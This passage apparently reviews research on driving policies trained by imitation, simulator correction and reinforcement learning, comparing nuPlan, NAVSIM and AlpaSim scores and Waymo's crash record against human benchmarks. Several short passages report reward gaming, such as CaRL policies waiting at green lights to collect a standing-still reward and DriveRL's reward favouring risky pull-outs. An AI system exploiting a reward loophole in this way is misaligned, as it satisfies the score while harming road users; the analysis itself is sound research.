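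NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the page of the competition that Lao Siji entered, lists two errors in the scorer. The scorer wrongly failed cars for leaving the route corridor, and in some scenes it recorded violations by a car that followed the recorded path exactly. The organisers have fixed both errors. Gao and colleagues mark some of their development comparisons as using the original scorer.

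The main test has 433 scenes, none of which were among the 719 used for training. The method's settings were also chosen on these 433 scenes, so the results probably overstate its performance somewhat. A version of the policy ranked third on the competition's private leaderboard, which is an independent check. The figures for Lao Siji below are averages over three training runs, which used different random seeds and scored 0.908, 0.912 and 0.902.

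| | Off road or off route | At-fault front collision | Other | All zero scores | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 | 0.377 |
| After training on human logs | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 | 0.766 |
| Lao Siji | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 | 0.907 |

The second row is the useful comparison because the shipped model had no way to receive a route. Correction in the simulator eliminated more than half of the remaining failures. Turns improved most, with route exits falling from 21 scenes to 3 and off-road endings from 14 to 6. Among scenes that did not score zero, the average score rose only from about 0.97 to 0.99, so nearly all of the gain came from staying on the road and the route rather than from faster progress.

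The corrected samples account for most of this. Without them in the final training, the mean score falls by 0.117. Removing the human examples in which the car was artificially shifted, much like ChauffeurNet's, lowers another policy's score by 0.063, even though all the simulator driving remains. Gao and colleagues suggest that shifted examples cover positions around every recorded moment, while the simulator adds only the positions that an earlier policy reached.

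Front collisions did not fall. Over the three runs, the policy caused 44, mostly by hitting crossing or oncoming traffic or standing vehicles at junctions. In 31 of the 35 cases where the human's timing is known, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's rule for restoring speed may have contributed. Without the hand-written limit based on the vehicle ahead, front collisions rise from 15 scenes to 76.

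The policy was also tested in HUGSIM, another simulator of reconstructed scenes, where it had no training. Its route completion was higher than the shipped model's (0.535 versus 0.217), but its no-collision score was lower (0.771 versus 0.819). The shipped model has few collisions because it often stalls, and a stationary car rarely causes one.

### Closer to the human, further from safe driving

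Gao and colleagues also tried training for longer on human logs before the simulator stage. Of the related versions, this one predicted the human's motion best but added the most at-fault failures. Its mean score was not clearly different, and most of these trials used a single seed, so the result would be weak evidence on its own.

In earlier work, Bansal and colleagues also found that a model trained by plain imitation had smaller errors on recorded driving than the final ChauffeurNet, even though ChauffeurNet drove far better when it controlled the car. In the tests by Goff and colleagues, the version that passed 5 of 24 lane tests had an average error of 0.361 against the human path, while the version trained in the world model passed all 24 with an error of 0.394. These errors are open-loop, meaning they are measured without the policy controlling the car, so extra training can reduce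 them without improving what the policy does away from the human's path.

The log becomes less useful away from the human's path. If the policy reaches a junction 2 seconds late, the log still shows what the human did 2 seconds earlier, in different traffic. Directly copying the human logs from the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. By Gao and colleagues' description, their teacher still uses the human's placement within the lane, clearance from obstacles and sometimes speed in such positions, although they conclude that the method takes only lane placement from the log. Openpilot's own teacher relies on the log even more, since it aims for the human's later position. The finding therefore applies to this method and its replayed traffic, and other ways of using the log may work better.

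### Changes with no clear effect

The three seeds differ slightly by chance, so Gao and colleagues count a difference as resolved only if it exceeds 0.020 with three seeds, or 0.034 with one. These changes to the final training or to the speed layer stayed within that range:

| Change | Effect on mean score |
|---|---|
| Remove samples that have penalties but no target path | −0.008 |
| Keep those samples but drop their clearance penalty | −0.007 |
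| Stop copying the shipped model's other outputs on them | +0.007 |
| Change when they enter training | +0.012 |
| Remove samples that preserve the shipped model's behaviour | −0.005 |
| Remove two rules written for the competition | −0.007 |

The fifth pass through the scenes also had no effect distinguishable from noise (−0.006), and neither did making the car stop exactly where the human stopped and for as long. In replayed traffic, a car that sets off late gets hit from behind, and waiting at a red light doesn't raise its score.

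An unresolved effect may still matter for safety, since a difference of 0.020 is equivalent to almost nine of the 433 scenes going from full marks to zero. The effects in the first two rows also depend on what else is in the training data. The same penalised samples raised the score by 0.111 for a policy that had no target paths to learn from.

### Searching for a better action after a failure

The method in *Learning from Mistakes*, by Gong, Wang and colleagues (not the paper on expert takeovers with the same short title), corrects speed as well as steering. The planner chooses among 4,096 candidate trajectories and starts as a clone trained on a million nuPlan samples. It then drives in nuPlan among traffic that does not react to it. When it crashes or leaves the road, a program checks each moment of the preceding four seconds for a safer candidate and discards the moments where no candidate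 works. The program also examines near misses and places where the planner's speed or waiting differed markedly from the human's.

The program rates candidates by safety, progress and similar rules, and by their resemblance to the human's driving. Resemblance has a weight of 0.80 when the car is within about a metre of the human's position, 0.05 when it is further out, and zero beyond about 5 metres or 45 degrees. To limit forgetting, each round of training mixes the new corrections with up to 4,096 old ones.

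| | Before | After five rounds | Log replay (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, non-reactive | 75.39 | 91.26 | 93.53 |
| Val14, reactive | 73.87 | 85.38 | 80.32 |
| Test14-hard, non-reactive | 60.67 | 83.51 | 85.96 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | 65.25 | 78.38 | 68.80 |
| Test14-random, non-reactive | 70.74 | 92.25 | 94.03 |
| Test14-random, reactive | 72.96 | 87.99 | 75.86 |

Safety improved on Test14-hard with non-reactive traffic. The collision sub-score rose from 75.6 to 93.2 and the time-to-collision sub-score from 64.8 to 85.3, while progress fell from 94.8 to 91.8. Progress had dropped to 74.7 after the first round, so the planner became much more cautious at first and later recovered most of the lost progress.

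The serious weakness is that the planner practised on the test scenes. Gong and colleagues show that training on the human logs of those scenes barely raises the score (60.67 to 60.79), so the planner's improvement didn't come from simply copying the human's path. But the planner had up to five rounds to correct its failures in each scene, and the other vehicles followed the same recorded paths every time. With reactive traffic, the score still rose from 65.25 to 78.38, which shows that the corrections also help when traffic behaves differently on the same streets. It doesn't show how the planner would do on new streets. Lao Siji was at least tested on scenes absent from its training.

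The same experiment supports the finding about logs when the car is away from the human's path. When the corrections steered the car back towards the human's recorded driving, the score peaked at 67.34 and fell to 63.58 by the fifth round. With corrections found by the search, and without the memory of old corrections, it peaked at 79.51 and fell to 76.17.

### Which drivers these policies outdo

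Both methods beat a clone of human driving, the first of the four comparisons, though Lao Siji does so only in staying on the road and route. Unlike the clones, both were trained with the help of a map-based teacher or scoring rules, and many hours of simulated driving.

Neither paper shows that its policy is safer than the average recorded driver. After five rounds, the planner in *Learning from Mistakes* scores below the human in all three non-reactive tests. Its best result from ten rounds on Test14-hard, 86.54, is slightly above the human's 85.96, but the researchers chose that round by its score on the same test. The higher reactive scores are weak evidence, as with ICDP. Gao and colleagues give no human score, but their policy fails in 35 of 433 short scenes, and careful human drivers would be very unlikely to fail that often. Neither paper makes the third comparison, with the best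 driver in the same situation.

The results bear most directly on the fourth comparison, safety where no demonstrator went. The policies recover from positions that the human never occupied. The most direct evidence is the 20 displaced starts for ChauffeurNet and the 24 for openpilot, all of it from simulation. Mostly, only the car's place in the lane is new, since the street and the traffic come from a recording or a simple simulator.

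Errors in the images could make a simulated recovery easier than a real one. Goff and colleagues found that the flaws in shifted images grow with the car's distance from the recorded path, and that a policy can learn to read its position from them. To prevent this, they limit how much information the image network passes on. In the world model, by contrast, the generated video showed a smaller drift than the half metre they commanded. *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai's release note for its first model trained entirely in a learned simulator, argues that a policy smaller than its simulator won't exploit such flaws, but it doesn't test this. AlpaSim reconstructs scenes by another technique, and Lao Siji's frozen image network may limit the problem. Finding out how much of the recovery depends on the simulator's images would require driving the corrected policy on real roads from deliberately displaced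 positions.

The other cars in AlpaSim repeat their recorded motion, so Lao Siji's results don't measure how its recoveries would affect other drivers. A car that drifts a metre towards the next lane and then returns passes the test if it doesn't hit another car. A real driver in that lane might have braked or swerved and been hit by the car behind. The test can also overcount collisions, because some of the drivers hit at junctions would have seen the car coming and slowed down.

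## Logs as starting points for simulated practice: DriveRL and the replayed human

Lao Siji and the planner in *Learning from Mistakes* practised in simulation after first learning from human trajectories. DriveRL, described in Xiaomi's report *DriveZero*, starts from random weights and never imitates a human trajectory. It uses nuPlan's recordings only to set up scenes and choose destinations. The policy learns to drive by trial and error in a simulator, where it is penalised for crashing. It is therefore not strictly an offline policy, although it never trains in a real car.

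### A recorded opening and a simulated sequel

Each simulated world starts with two seconds of a recorded scene. Each of the 922,703 scenes supplies a map, the surrounding road users, and one or two goal points based on where the human went later in the recording. The policy then drives for up to 22 seconds. Five times a second, it chooses how sharply to change its acceleration and how fast to turn the wheels. It receives the exact positions and speeds of up to 95 other road users instead of camera images.

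In half of the worlds, the other road users repeat their recorded motion. In the other half, the vehicles follow IDM, the car-following formula from nuPlan's reactive test, while pedestrians still do what they did in the recording. Hard braking by the car ahead is rare in logs, so the simulator can add it. Each vehicle ahead of the test car has a 3% chance of becoming a candidate for emergency braking. At each step, a candidate has a 5% chance of braking to a stop, at up to 10 m/s².

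Some road users appear only partway through a recording. The simulator adds them only while the test car is within 5 metres of the human's position and 20 degrees of the human's heading, because otherwise they might appear on top of it. A policy that gets more than 5 metres ahead of or behind the human therefore meets fewer new road users than the human did.

Training ran 196,608 worlds at once on 96 GPUs for about 21 hours. This amounted to roughly 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving, more than 2,000 times the length of nuPlan's recordings. Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how far each update can change the policy.

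### What the reward pays for

The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big).$$

The hard penalty $h_t$ is −1 for a collision. For leaving the road, it starts from −2 and depends on speed. Either event ends the run and sets $d_t$ to 1, which cancels the rest of the reward for that step. The goal bonus $g_t$ is 0.5 and applies once, when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. The six quality scores $q_{t,k}$ range from 0 to 1 and cover lane crossing, distance from the lane centre, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding.

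Because the scores multiply, a smooth ride can't make up for a near miss. Six scores of 0.9 give 0.53, and a single zero reduces the quality reward for that step to zero. Dividing by 110, the number of steps in a run, limits the total quality reward to 1.

The relative sizes of these rewards can favor dangerous gambles. Suppose that halfway through a run the policy can reach its goal only by pulling out in front of another car. Waiting earns the remaining 0.5 for good driving. Pulling out earns that plus the bonus for reaching the goal if it works, and −1 if it ends in a crash. Ignoring the discount factor, pulling out has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below 25%. The time-to-collision score would lower that threshold somewhat, and in most scenes the car can reach its goal without such a gamble.

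The version of DriveRL with the published scores was trained without a penalty for running red lights. In a separate, smaller experiment, the Xiaomi team added one. The rate at which the policy ran red lights in scenes where the human had obeyed them fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. nuPlan's scores don't count red-light violations, so the policy that ran more red lights ranked higher.

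Rewards can have odder loopholes. *CaRL* describes policies that learned to wait at green lights because an older reward gave full marks for standing still at red ones. The lights in that simulator were red most of the time, so waiting for the next red was an easy way to get reward.

### Checking alternatives before acting

DriveRL can also compare several actions before choosing one. The default is the policy's most likely action. DriveRL samples up to 63 alternatives from the policy and simulates one second of driving after each, assuming that other road users keep their present acceleration and rate of turn. It adds the reward for that second to the critic's estimate of later reward. The car switches to the best alternative only if its total exceeds the default's by more than 0.03, which is about the reward for two-thirds of a second of faultless driving. Smaller differences may be due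 to errors in the critic or the forecast.

The search raises the mean of the six nuPlan scores from 93.01 to 93.57 with 64 candidates, but only to 93.12 with 8. The policy generates all the candidates, so the search is unlikely to find a manoeuvre that training made very improbable.

### How much of the lead over the human is safety

Even without the search, DriveRL scores above log replay in all six tests.

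| | Log replay (human) | DriveRL | Lead | DriveRL's collision sub-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, non-reactive | 93.53 | 95.16 | 1.63 | 98.75 |
| Test14-hard, non-reactive | 85.96 | 89.97 | 4.01 | 98.90 |
| Test14-random, non-reactive | 94.03 | 94.50 | 0.47 | 98.08 |
| Val14, reactive | 80.32 | 94.25 | 13.93 | 98.57 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | 68.80 | 89.18 | 20.38 | 97.43 |
| Test14-random, reactive | 75.86 | 95.00 | 19.14 | 98.85 |

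This result is stronger than any in the earlier sections because the lead extends to the non-reactive tests, where the replayed human is hard to beat. The smallest lead is weak evidence, however, because Test14-random has 261 scenes, so a single scene going from zero to full marks adds 0.38 points to the score.

The appendix of *DriveZero* breaks down DriveRL's scores but not the human's, so the human sub-scores for non-reactive Val14 come from Dauner and colleagues. The last column estimates how much each difference raises or lowers DriveRL's total.

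| Val14, non-reactive | Human | DriveRL | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 99 | 98.75 | −0.2 |
| Stays on drivable surface | 98 | 100.00 | +1.9 |
| Keeps out of oncoming traffic | 99 | 99.60 | +0.6 |
| At least 20% of the human's progress | 100 | 98.93 | −1.0 |
| Time to collision | 94 | 95.97 | +0.6 |
| Progress | 99 | 96.30 | −0.8 |
| Speed limit | 97 | 98.80 | +0.4 |
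| Comfort | 99 | 98.84 | 0.0 |

The effects add up to about 1.5, close to the actual lead of 1.63. They are rough because the human's figures are rounded to whole numbers, and a rounding error of half a point in one of the first four rows shifts the total by nearly half a point.

The largest part of DriveRL's lead over the replayed human comes from staying on the road, and at least some of that reflects the controller's drift during log replay. The gains in time to collision and speed limit compliance are better evidence of driving habits. Together they add about a point, but DriveRL loses nearly twice that by making less progress, including in 12 scenes where it covered less than a fifth of the human's distance. On Val14, then, DriveRL seems to keep slightly larger margins than the human and obey the speed limit more often, but it doesn't collide less often.

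The collision figures can't be real crash rates. DriveRL's sub-score is equivalent to 14 failed scenes out of 1,118, or one every 20 minutes of driving, and the replayed human's is about the same. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer++*, put the ordinary US rate at one collision in about 16,000 hours. Nearly all of the human's failures must therefore come from bad annotations or the controller. Some of DriveRL's probably do too, but nobody has sorted the real ones from the false.

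On reactive Val14, DriveRL's lead over the replayed human comes almost entirely from a 13-point difference in the collision sub-score. The replayed human can't respond to the reactive traffic, so this difference is not evidence that DriveRL is safer than a person. The 4-point lead on non-reactive Test14-hard is the best candidate for a real improvement, but its source is unknown because no human sub-scores are available for either Test14 set.

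### Other ways to a similar score

CaRL also learned by trial and error in nuPlan, with a simpler reward. The reward is the share of the route completed, reduced by a factor for lesser faults such as speeding, and a major fault such as a collision ends the run. CaRL trained on 500 million steps, about a hundredth of DriveRL's total. *CaRL* reports scores of 91.3 on non-reactive Val14 and 90.6 on reactive. *DriveZero* lists 93.87 and 93.12 for CaRL without explaining the difference. CaRL's non-reactive score is below the human's in the first paper and just above it in the second, so a lead this small can depend on the version tested.

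GigaFlow, a 2025 system by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, used self-play. The other vehicles run copies of the policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does. According to *DriveZero*, GigaFlow scores 93.80 on reactive Val14 without human data.

Xiong and colleagues at Applied Intuition went further and used only the maps from nuPlan. Their simulator places cars at random on the lanes and gives them random goals 20 to 100 metres ahead. It also varies the weights in each car's reward, so the policy trains among drivers with different priorities. After 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, the policy scores 94.19 on Val14, within a point of DriveRL, and 70.87 on InterPlan, where ICDP scored 62.7. Since a policy can do this well without any recorded scenes, DriveRL's score probably depends little on the recordings and mostly on the simulator and the reward.

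A planner with no learning also gets fairly close to DriveRL. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests 16 combinations of textbook methods. The best on nuPlan follows the route and uses a lattice: it generates many candidate curves with different sideways offsets, durations and final speeds, then takes the highest-ranked one that avoids a collision. It scores 90.0 on non-reactive Val14 and 90.4 on reactive. On Test14-hard it scores 75.3 and 79.3. On both sets, it beats the replayed human by about 10 points in reactive traffic but loses to the human in non-reactive traffic. DriveRL is clearly better than the lattice planner, particularly on Test14-hard, but hand-written rules can achieve most of its lead over the replayed human in reactive traffic.

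The lattice planner assumes that other road users will keep their current velocity. This crude forecast works well in nuPlan, which suggests that the traffic there is easy to predict. HUGSIM also inserts cars that steer at the test car, and Look found that the best textbook planner did no better against those cars than the learned planner it replaced.

### The same traffic in practice and in the test

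Half of DriveRL's training worlds use replayed traffic and half use IDM traffic, the same two kinds used in the nuPlan tests. The policy trained for about 165 simulated years with each. It could learn, for example, that an IDM car almost never leaves the centre of its lane, and rely on that when planning.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), policies trained directly against replayed human traffic caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes when tested with replayed traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when tested among copies of themselves. DriveRL's mixture should reduce this reliance on familiar traffic, since a trick that works only on replayed cars will fail in half of its simulated worlds. But a habit that works on both kinds of simulated traffic and not on human drivers would survive training and raise all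 six scores.

*nuPlan-R* offers a way to look for such habits, because its learned traffic model behaves differently from both. In one junction scene, an IDM car follows its lane centre straight into the test car's path, while the learned car adjusts its turn to leave room. These are some of the results on Test14-hard:

| | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay (human) | 68.80 | 85.85 |
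| PDM-Hybrid (rules with a learned correction) | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner (clone) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (clone) | 60.34 | 73.41 |

PDM-Hybrid drops from first among the planners to third, behind both clones. On Test14-random, the changes are smaller and PDM-Closed stays first. On Test14-hard, the three planners that use IDM themselves lose the most, between 4.8 and 8.6 points.

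Nobody has published a score for DriveRL in the learned traffic. It would lead the human by 3.3 points if its 89.18 on Test14-hard carried over unchanged, but would fall behind if it lost half as many points as PDM-Closed did. Its lead in the non-reactive test on the same scenes doesn't depend on IDM, which is some reason to expect it to do better than the rule-based planners in the learned traffic.

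The Xiaomi team seems to share the doubt about the test traffic. They also trained a version with self-play, in which the policy controls up to ten of the other vehicles as well. Its mean nuPlan score was 93.11, compared with 93.01 for DriveRL. They attribute the small difference to the benchmark, whose IDM vehicles don't reward more natural interaction, and they chose self-play for their real cars.

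### Driving that other people can't anticipate

A replayed driver never reacts to the test car, and an IDM driver never misjudges what it is about to do. A policy that darts through a gap with a second to spare loses few or no points in either kind of traffic, but on a real road it could startle the driver it cuts in front of. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a key challenge of self-play is keeping a policy human-like while it pursues its task.

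Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy with a reward only for arriving safely could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, provided that all the copies of it did the same. GigaFlow avoided this with nine separately tuned reward terms and randomised training conditions. They tried a small amount of human driving instead. Their reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a clone, $\tau$, on 30 minutes of recordings, about 200 scenes of nine seconds. The policy $\pi$ then learned by self-play with an added penalty,

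$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big],$$

where $o$ is what the car observes and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty grows when the policy gives a low probability to actions that the clone considers likely. It applies to the situations the policy reaches in simulation, not just to those in the recordings.

They tested the policies in 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes with replayed traffic.

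| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Off road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Average length of a drive | 3.8 s | 6.4 s |

Without human data, the policy rushes because a discounted reward is worth more the sooner it arrives. Adding human data slowed it down, and the videos show it keeping larger gaps and yielding at junctions. Crashes also became milder, with the share of collisions above 15 miles an hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the policy left the road more often, so the combined rate of collisions and road departures fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%.

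The final policy drove much better than the clone, so thirty minutes of mediocre imitation can give a policy some human conventions without passing on all of the clone's faults.

Part of the drop in collisions may come from how the test works. Replayed drivers act as if the test car were still where the human was, so a policy that keeps to the human's timing will fit in better with them, whether or not it is more considerate. With human data, the policy's average distance ahead of or behind the human fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6. On the 200 hardest scenes, the rate of at-fault collisions was still 2.1% to 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that replayed and IDM drivers are only stand-ins for people, and that performance on real roads is still unknown.

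DriveRL has no such anchor. Its scores for lane keeping, comfort and speed rule out the strangest behaviour, and its goal points follow where a human went, but nothing in its reward measures whether another driver could have predicted the policy's actions.

### From exact positions to cameras

DriveZero, the camera planner from the NAVSIM comparison, learned to drive by imitating DriveRL. For each recorded frame, DriveRL receives the true positions and drives for four simulated seconds, while the other road users follow the log. The resulting path becomes the training target. DriveZero receives four camera images of the same moment and proposes 64 paths. Training moves only the closest proposal towards the target, so the others can represent different manoeuvres. A separate part of the network learns to predict each path's NAVSIM sub-scores and uses them to pick the best path.

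DriveZero is thus still a clone, but of a simulated driver instead of a human one. Most of its training frames also start where the human was, so it could have the same trouble with drift as other clones. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example in which a car starts near the edge of the road. A camera planner trained through self-play slows down and steers back, while the same planner trained by cloning drifts off the road. This is a single scene, but it fits the earlier results on recovery.

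Replacing human paths with DriveRL's did not help by itself. In a comparison on NAVSIM with a smaller image network, training on human paths gave a score of 93.92 and training on DriveRL's gave 93.61. Adding paths that DriveRL generated for the same scenes with different destinations raised the score to 94.41 and the no-collision score from 98.60 to 99.17. A log can't provide these extra paths because it contains only the route the human took. The simulated teacher helped here by supplying more examples, and there is no sign that each example is safer than the human's.

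### Xiaomi's road trial

The Xiaomi team has also put DriveRL on a small fleet of real cars. DriveRL works from positions, unlike the camera-only DriveZero, so the cars need separate modules to detect other road users, map the lanes and supply the goal points. The team trained this version with self-play on the company's own logs. Most training scenes used accurate positions that software had worked out from the recordings, and some included the errors that the car's own detection makes.

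The published evidence is a description and a video of a drive on a crowded city street. The report doesn't give the distance driven or the number of interventions or collisions, and it doesn't compare the policy with a human driver on the same roads. The trial shows that a policy can drive among real people at least some of the time without ever having imitated a human trajectory. It would take far more driving to establish whether the policy drives more safely than human drivers.

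## From logs to public roads: Waymo's 2022 experiment and its crash record

Four years before the DriveRL report, Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo (2022) combined imitation with simulated practice in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, and describe this as the first use of the combination on a large amount of real driving. Waymo also runs a driverless taxi service and publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. It is much harder to tell how learning from recorded driving affects that rate.

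### A clone with a penalty for coming too close

The policy in the 2022 experiment maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The first term is the expected reward when the policy drives in a simulator. The second is ordinary cloning on the log $\mathcal D$, weighted by $\lambda$. Both terms shape the policy in familiar situations, but where the log has no examples, the policy learns mostly from the reward. Lu and colleagues call the method BC-SAC, after behaviour cloning and soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used.

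Since imitation already teaches the policy to drive normally, the reward can be simple:

$$r = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\, 0) + \text{clip}(d_{\text{edge}} - 1,\, -2,\, 0).$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, $d_{\text{edge}}$ is how far inside the road's edge the car is (negative if it has left the road), and "clip" keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 metres from a parked van and well inside the road gets a reward of −0.6. If it touches the van, it gets −1, and a car a metre off the road gets −2. A simpler reward that penalised only crashes and road departures led to more failures. This fits the earlier argument for proxies, which vary even when nobody crashes.

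The simulator starts from a ten-second recorded segment and moves the car with a simple model of steering and acceleration. All other road users repeat their recorded motion, so they don't react to what the car does. Lu and colleagues argue that the cloning term makes this limitation more tolerable because it keeps the policy close to the recorded path, where the replayed traffic is still realistic.

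### Failures on the hardest scenes

Most of the recorded segments are uneventful, so Lu and colleagues ranked 4 million of them by difficulty. They used a classifier that predicted whether one of Waymo's internal planners would collide, or nearly collide, if it drove the same scene in simulation. The classifier had learned from 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples labelled by people. Every method did best when it trained on the hardest 10% of segments.

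The table gives the share of test scenes in which the car hit something or left the road. MGAIL is an imitation method that also trains the policy in the simulator, so that a second network has more difficulty distinguishing the policy's driving from the human's. Progress is the distance the car covered as a share of the distance the recorded driver covered.

| | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Progress, all scenes |
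|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in failures of more than 38%, compares BC-SAC with MGAIL on the hardest 1% of scenes. Compared with the plain clone, the reduction is 55%. Of the roughly 1,200 scenes in the hardest 1%, BC-SAC failed in roughly 31, MGAIL in 51 and the clone in 69. These are averages over three training runs, and MGAIL's failure rate had a standard deviation of almost one percentage point across its runs, so the 38% is approximate.

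Training on harder scenes also reduced failures, even without a reward signal. A clone trained on all the recordings failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes, while one trained on the hardest tenth of the recordings failed in 5.79%.

BC-SAC has no such advantage on the full test set. MGAIL fails slightly less often, though the difference is within the variation between runs, and it makes much more progress along the route. BC-SAC's lower progress is unsurprising, because its reward doesn't include moving forward. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, which recovered much of the lost distance without greatly increasing failures.

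Strangely, BC-SAC also fails more often on all scenes than on the hardest 1%. This may be because the difficulty groups come from recordings made at a different time than those in the full test set, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The results for all scenes are therefore a poor guide to how the policy would do on easier versions of the same scenes.

The researchers sorted 40 failures of each policy by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of MGAIL's, a replayed road user hit the car because the car was no longer where the human had been. If these shares held for all failures in the hardest group, excluding such collisions would raise the reduction in failures from 38% to about 55%. However, seven of BC-SAC's failures and none of MGAIL's began with the car moving into another lane.

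The experiment uses the recorded drivers as a reference only for measuring progress. Lu and colleagues give no failure rate for the replayed human, which would presumably be close to zero. A policy that fails in 2.59% of ten-second scenes fails about once every six and a half minutes, and no careful driver does that even in difficult traffic. The experiment therefore supports only the easiest of the four comparisons, the one with other policies trained on the same recordings. *IGDrivSim* (2024) reports a similar gain on Waymo's public dataset, where adding a small reward term improved the safety metrics of a policy trained by imitation.

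### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The published percentages and differences imply that average human drivers would have been in about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance. Waymo's cars were in about 183, or 82% fewer. Human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and Waymo's cars were in about 3, or 95% fewer.

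If the human figures are exact, the 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, is 79% to 85% for the first reduction and 85% to 99% for the second. So only three serious crashes are enough to rule out a human-like rate, if the benchmark is roughly right.

The reductions differ by type of crash. The table shows injury crashes, whoever was at fault:

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
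|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the total reduction. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found the same 96% reduction at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles (95% interval 87% to 99%) in their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. For intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, they found a 91% reduction (76% to 98%). The advantage at intersections has therefore persisted as the mileage has grown nearly fivefold.

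Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. The nuPlan and NAVSIM scores don't count collisions from behind, so they leave out much of the remaining harm on real roads.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human crash rates come from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo's analysts keep only passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more frequent in dense areas.

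Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by city, mainly because the human benchmarks differ. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is 0.67 in San Francisco, 90% lower than the benchmark, and 0.56 in Phoenix, 71% lower.

People don't report every crash to the police, but federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. Waymo's analysts assume that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raise the human benchmark to compensate. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. The analysts don't adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any underreporting would make human drivers look too safe in those two comparisons.

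The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the effect on the comparison depends on how Waymo's trips are spread over the day compared with other drivers' trips.

### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the resulting crash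 rates at 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The 68% reduction is based on 64 Waymo crashes, so chance alone gives it an interval of roughly 60% to 76%. Judging which crashes people would report adds uncertainty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test and counted 26.8% of crashes as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS count. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, to 79, the reduction would still be 61%.

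The results vary more by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90%, although Waymo's covers only injury crashes and a longer period. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for reporting crashes to the police may explain the difference. The article also objects to using the average driver as the standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

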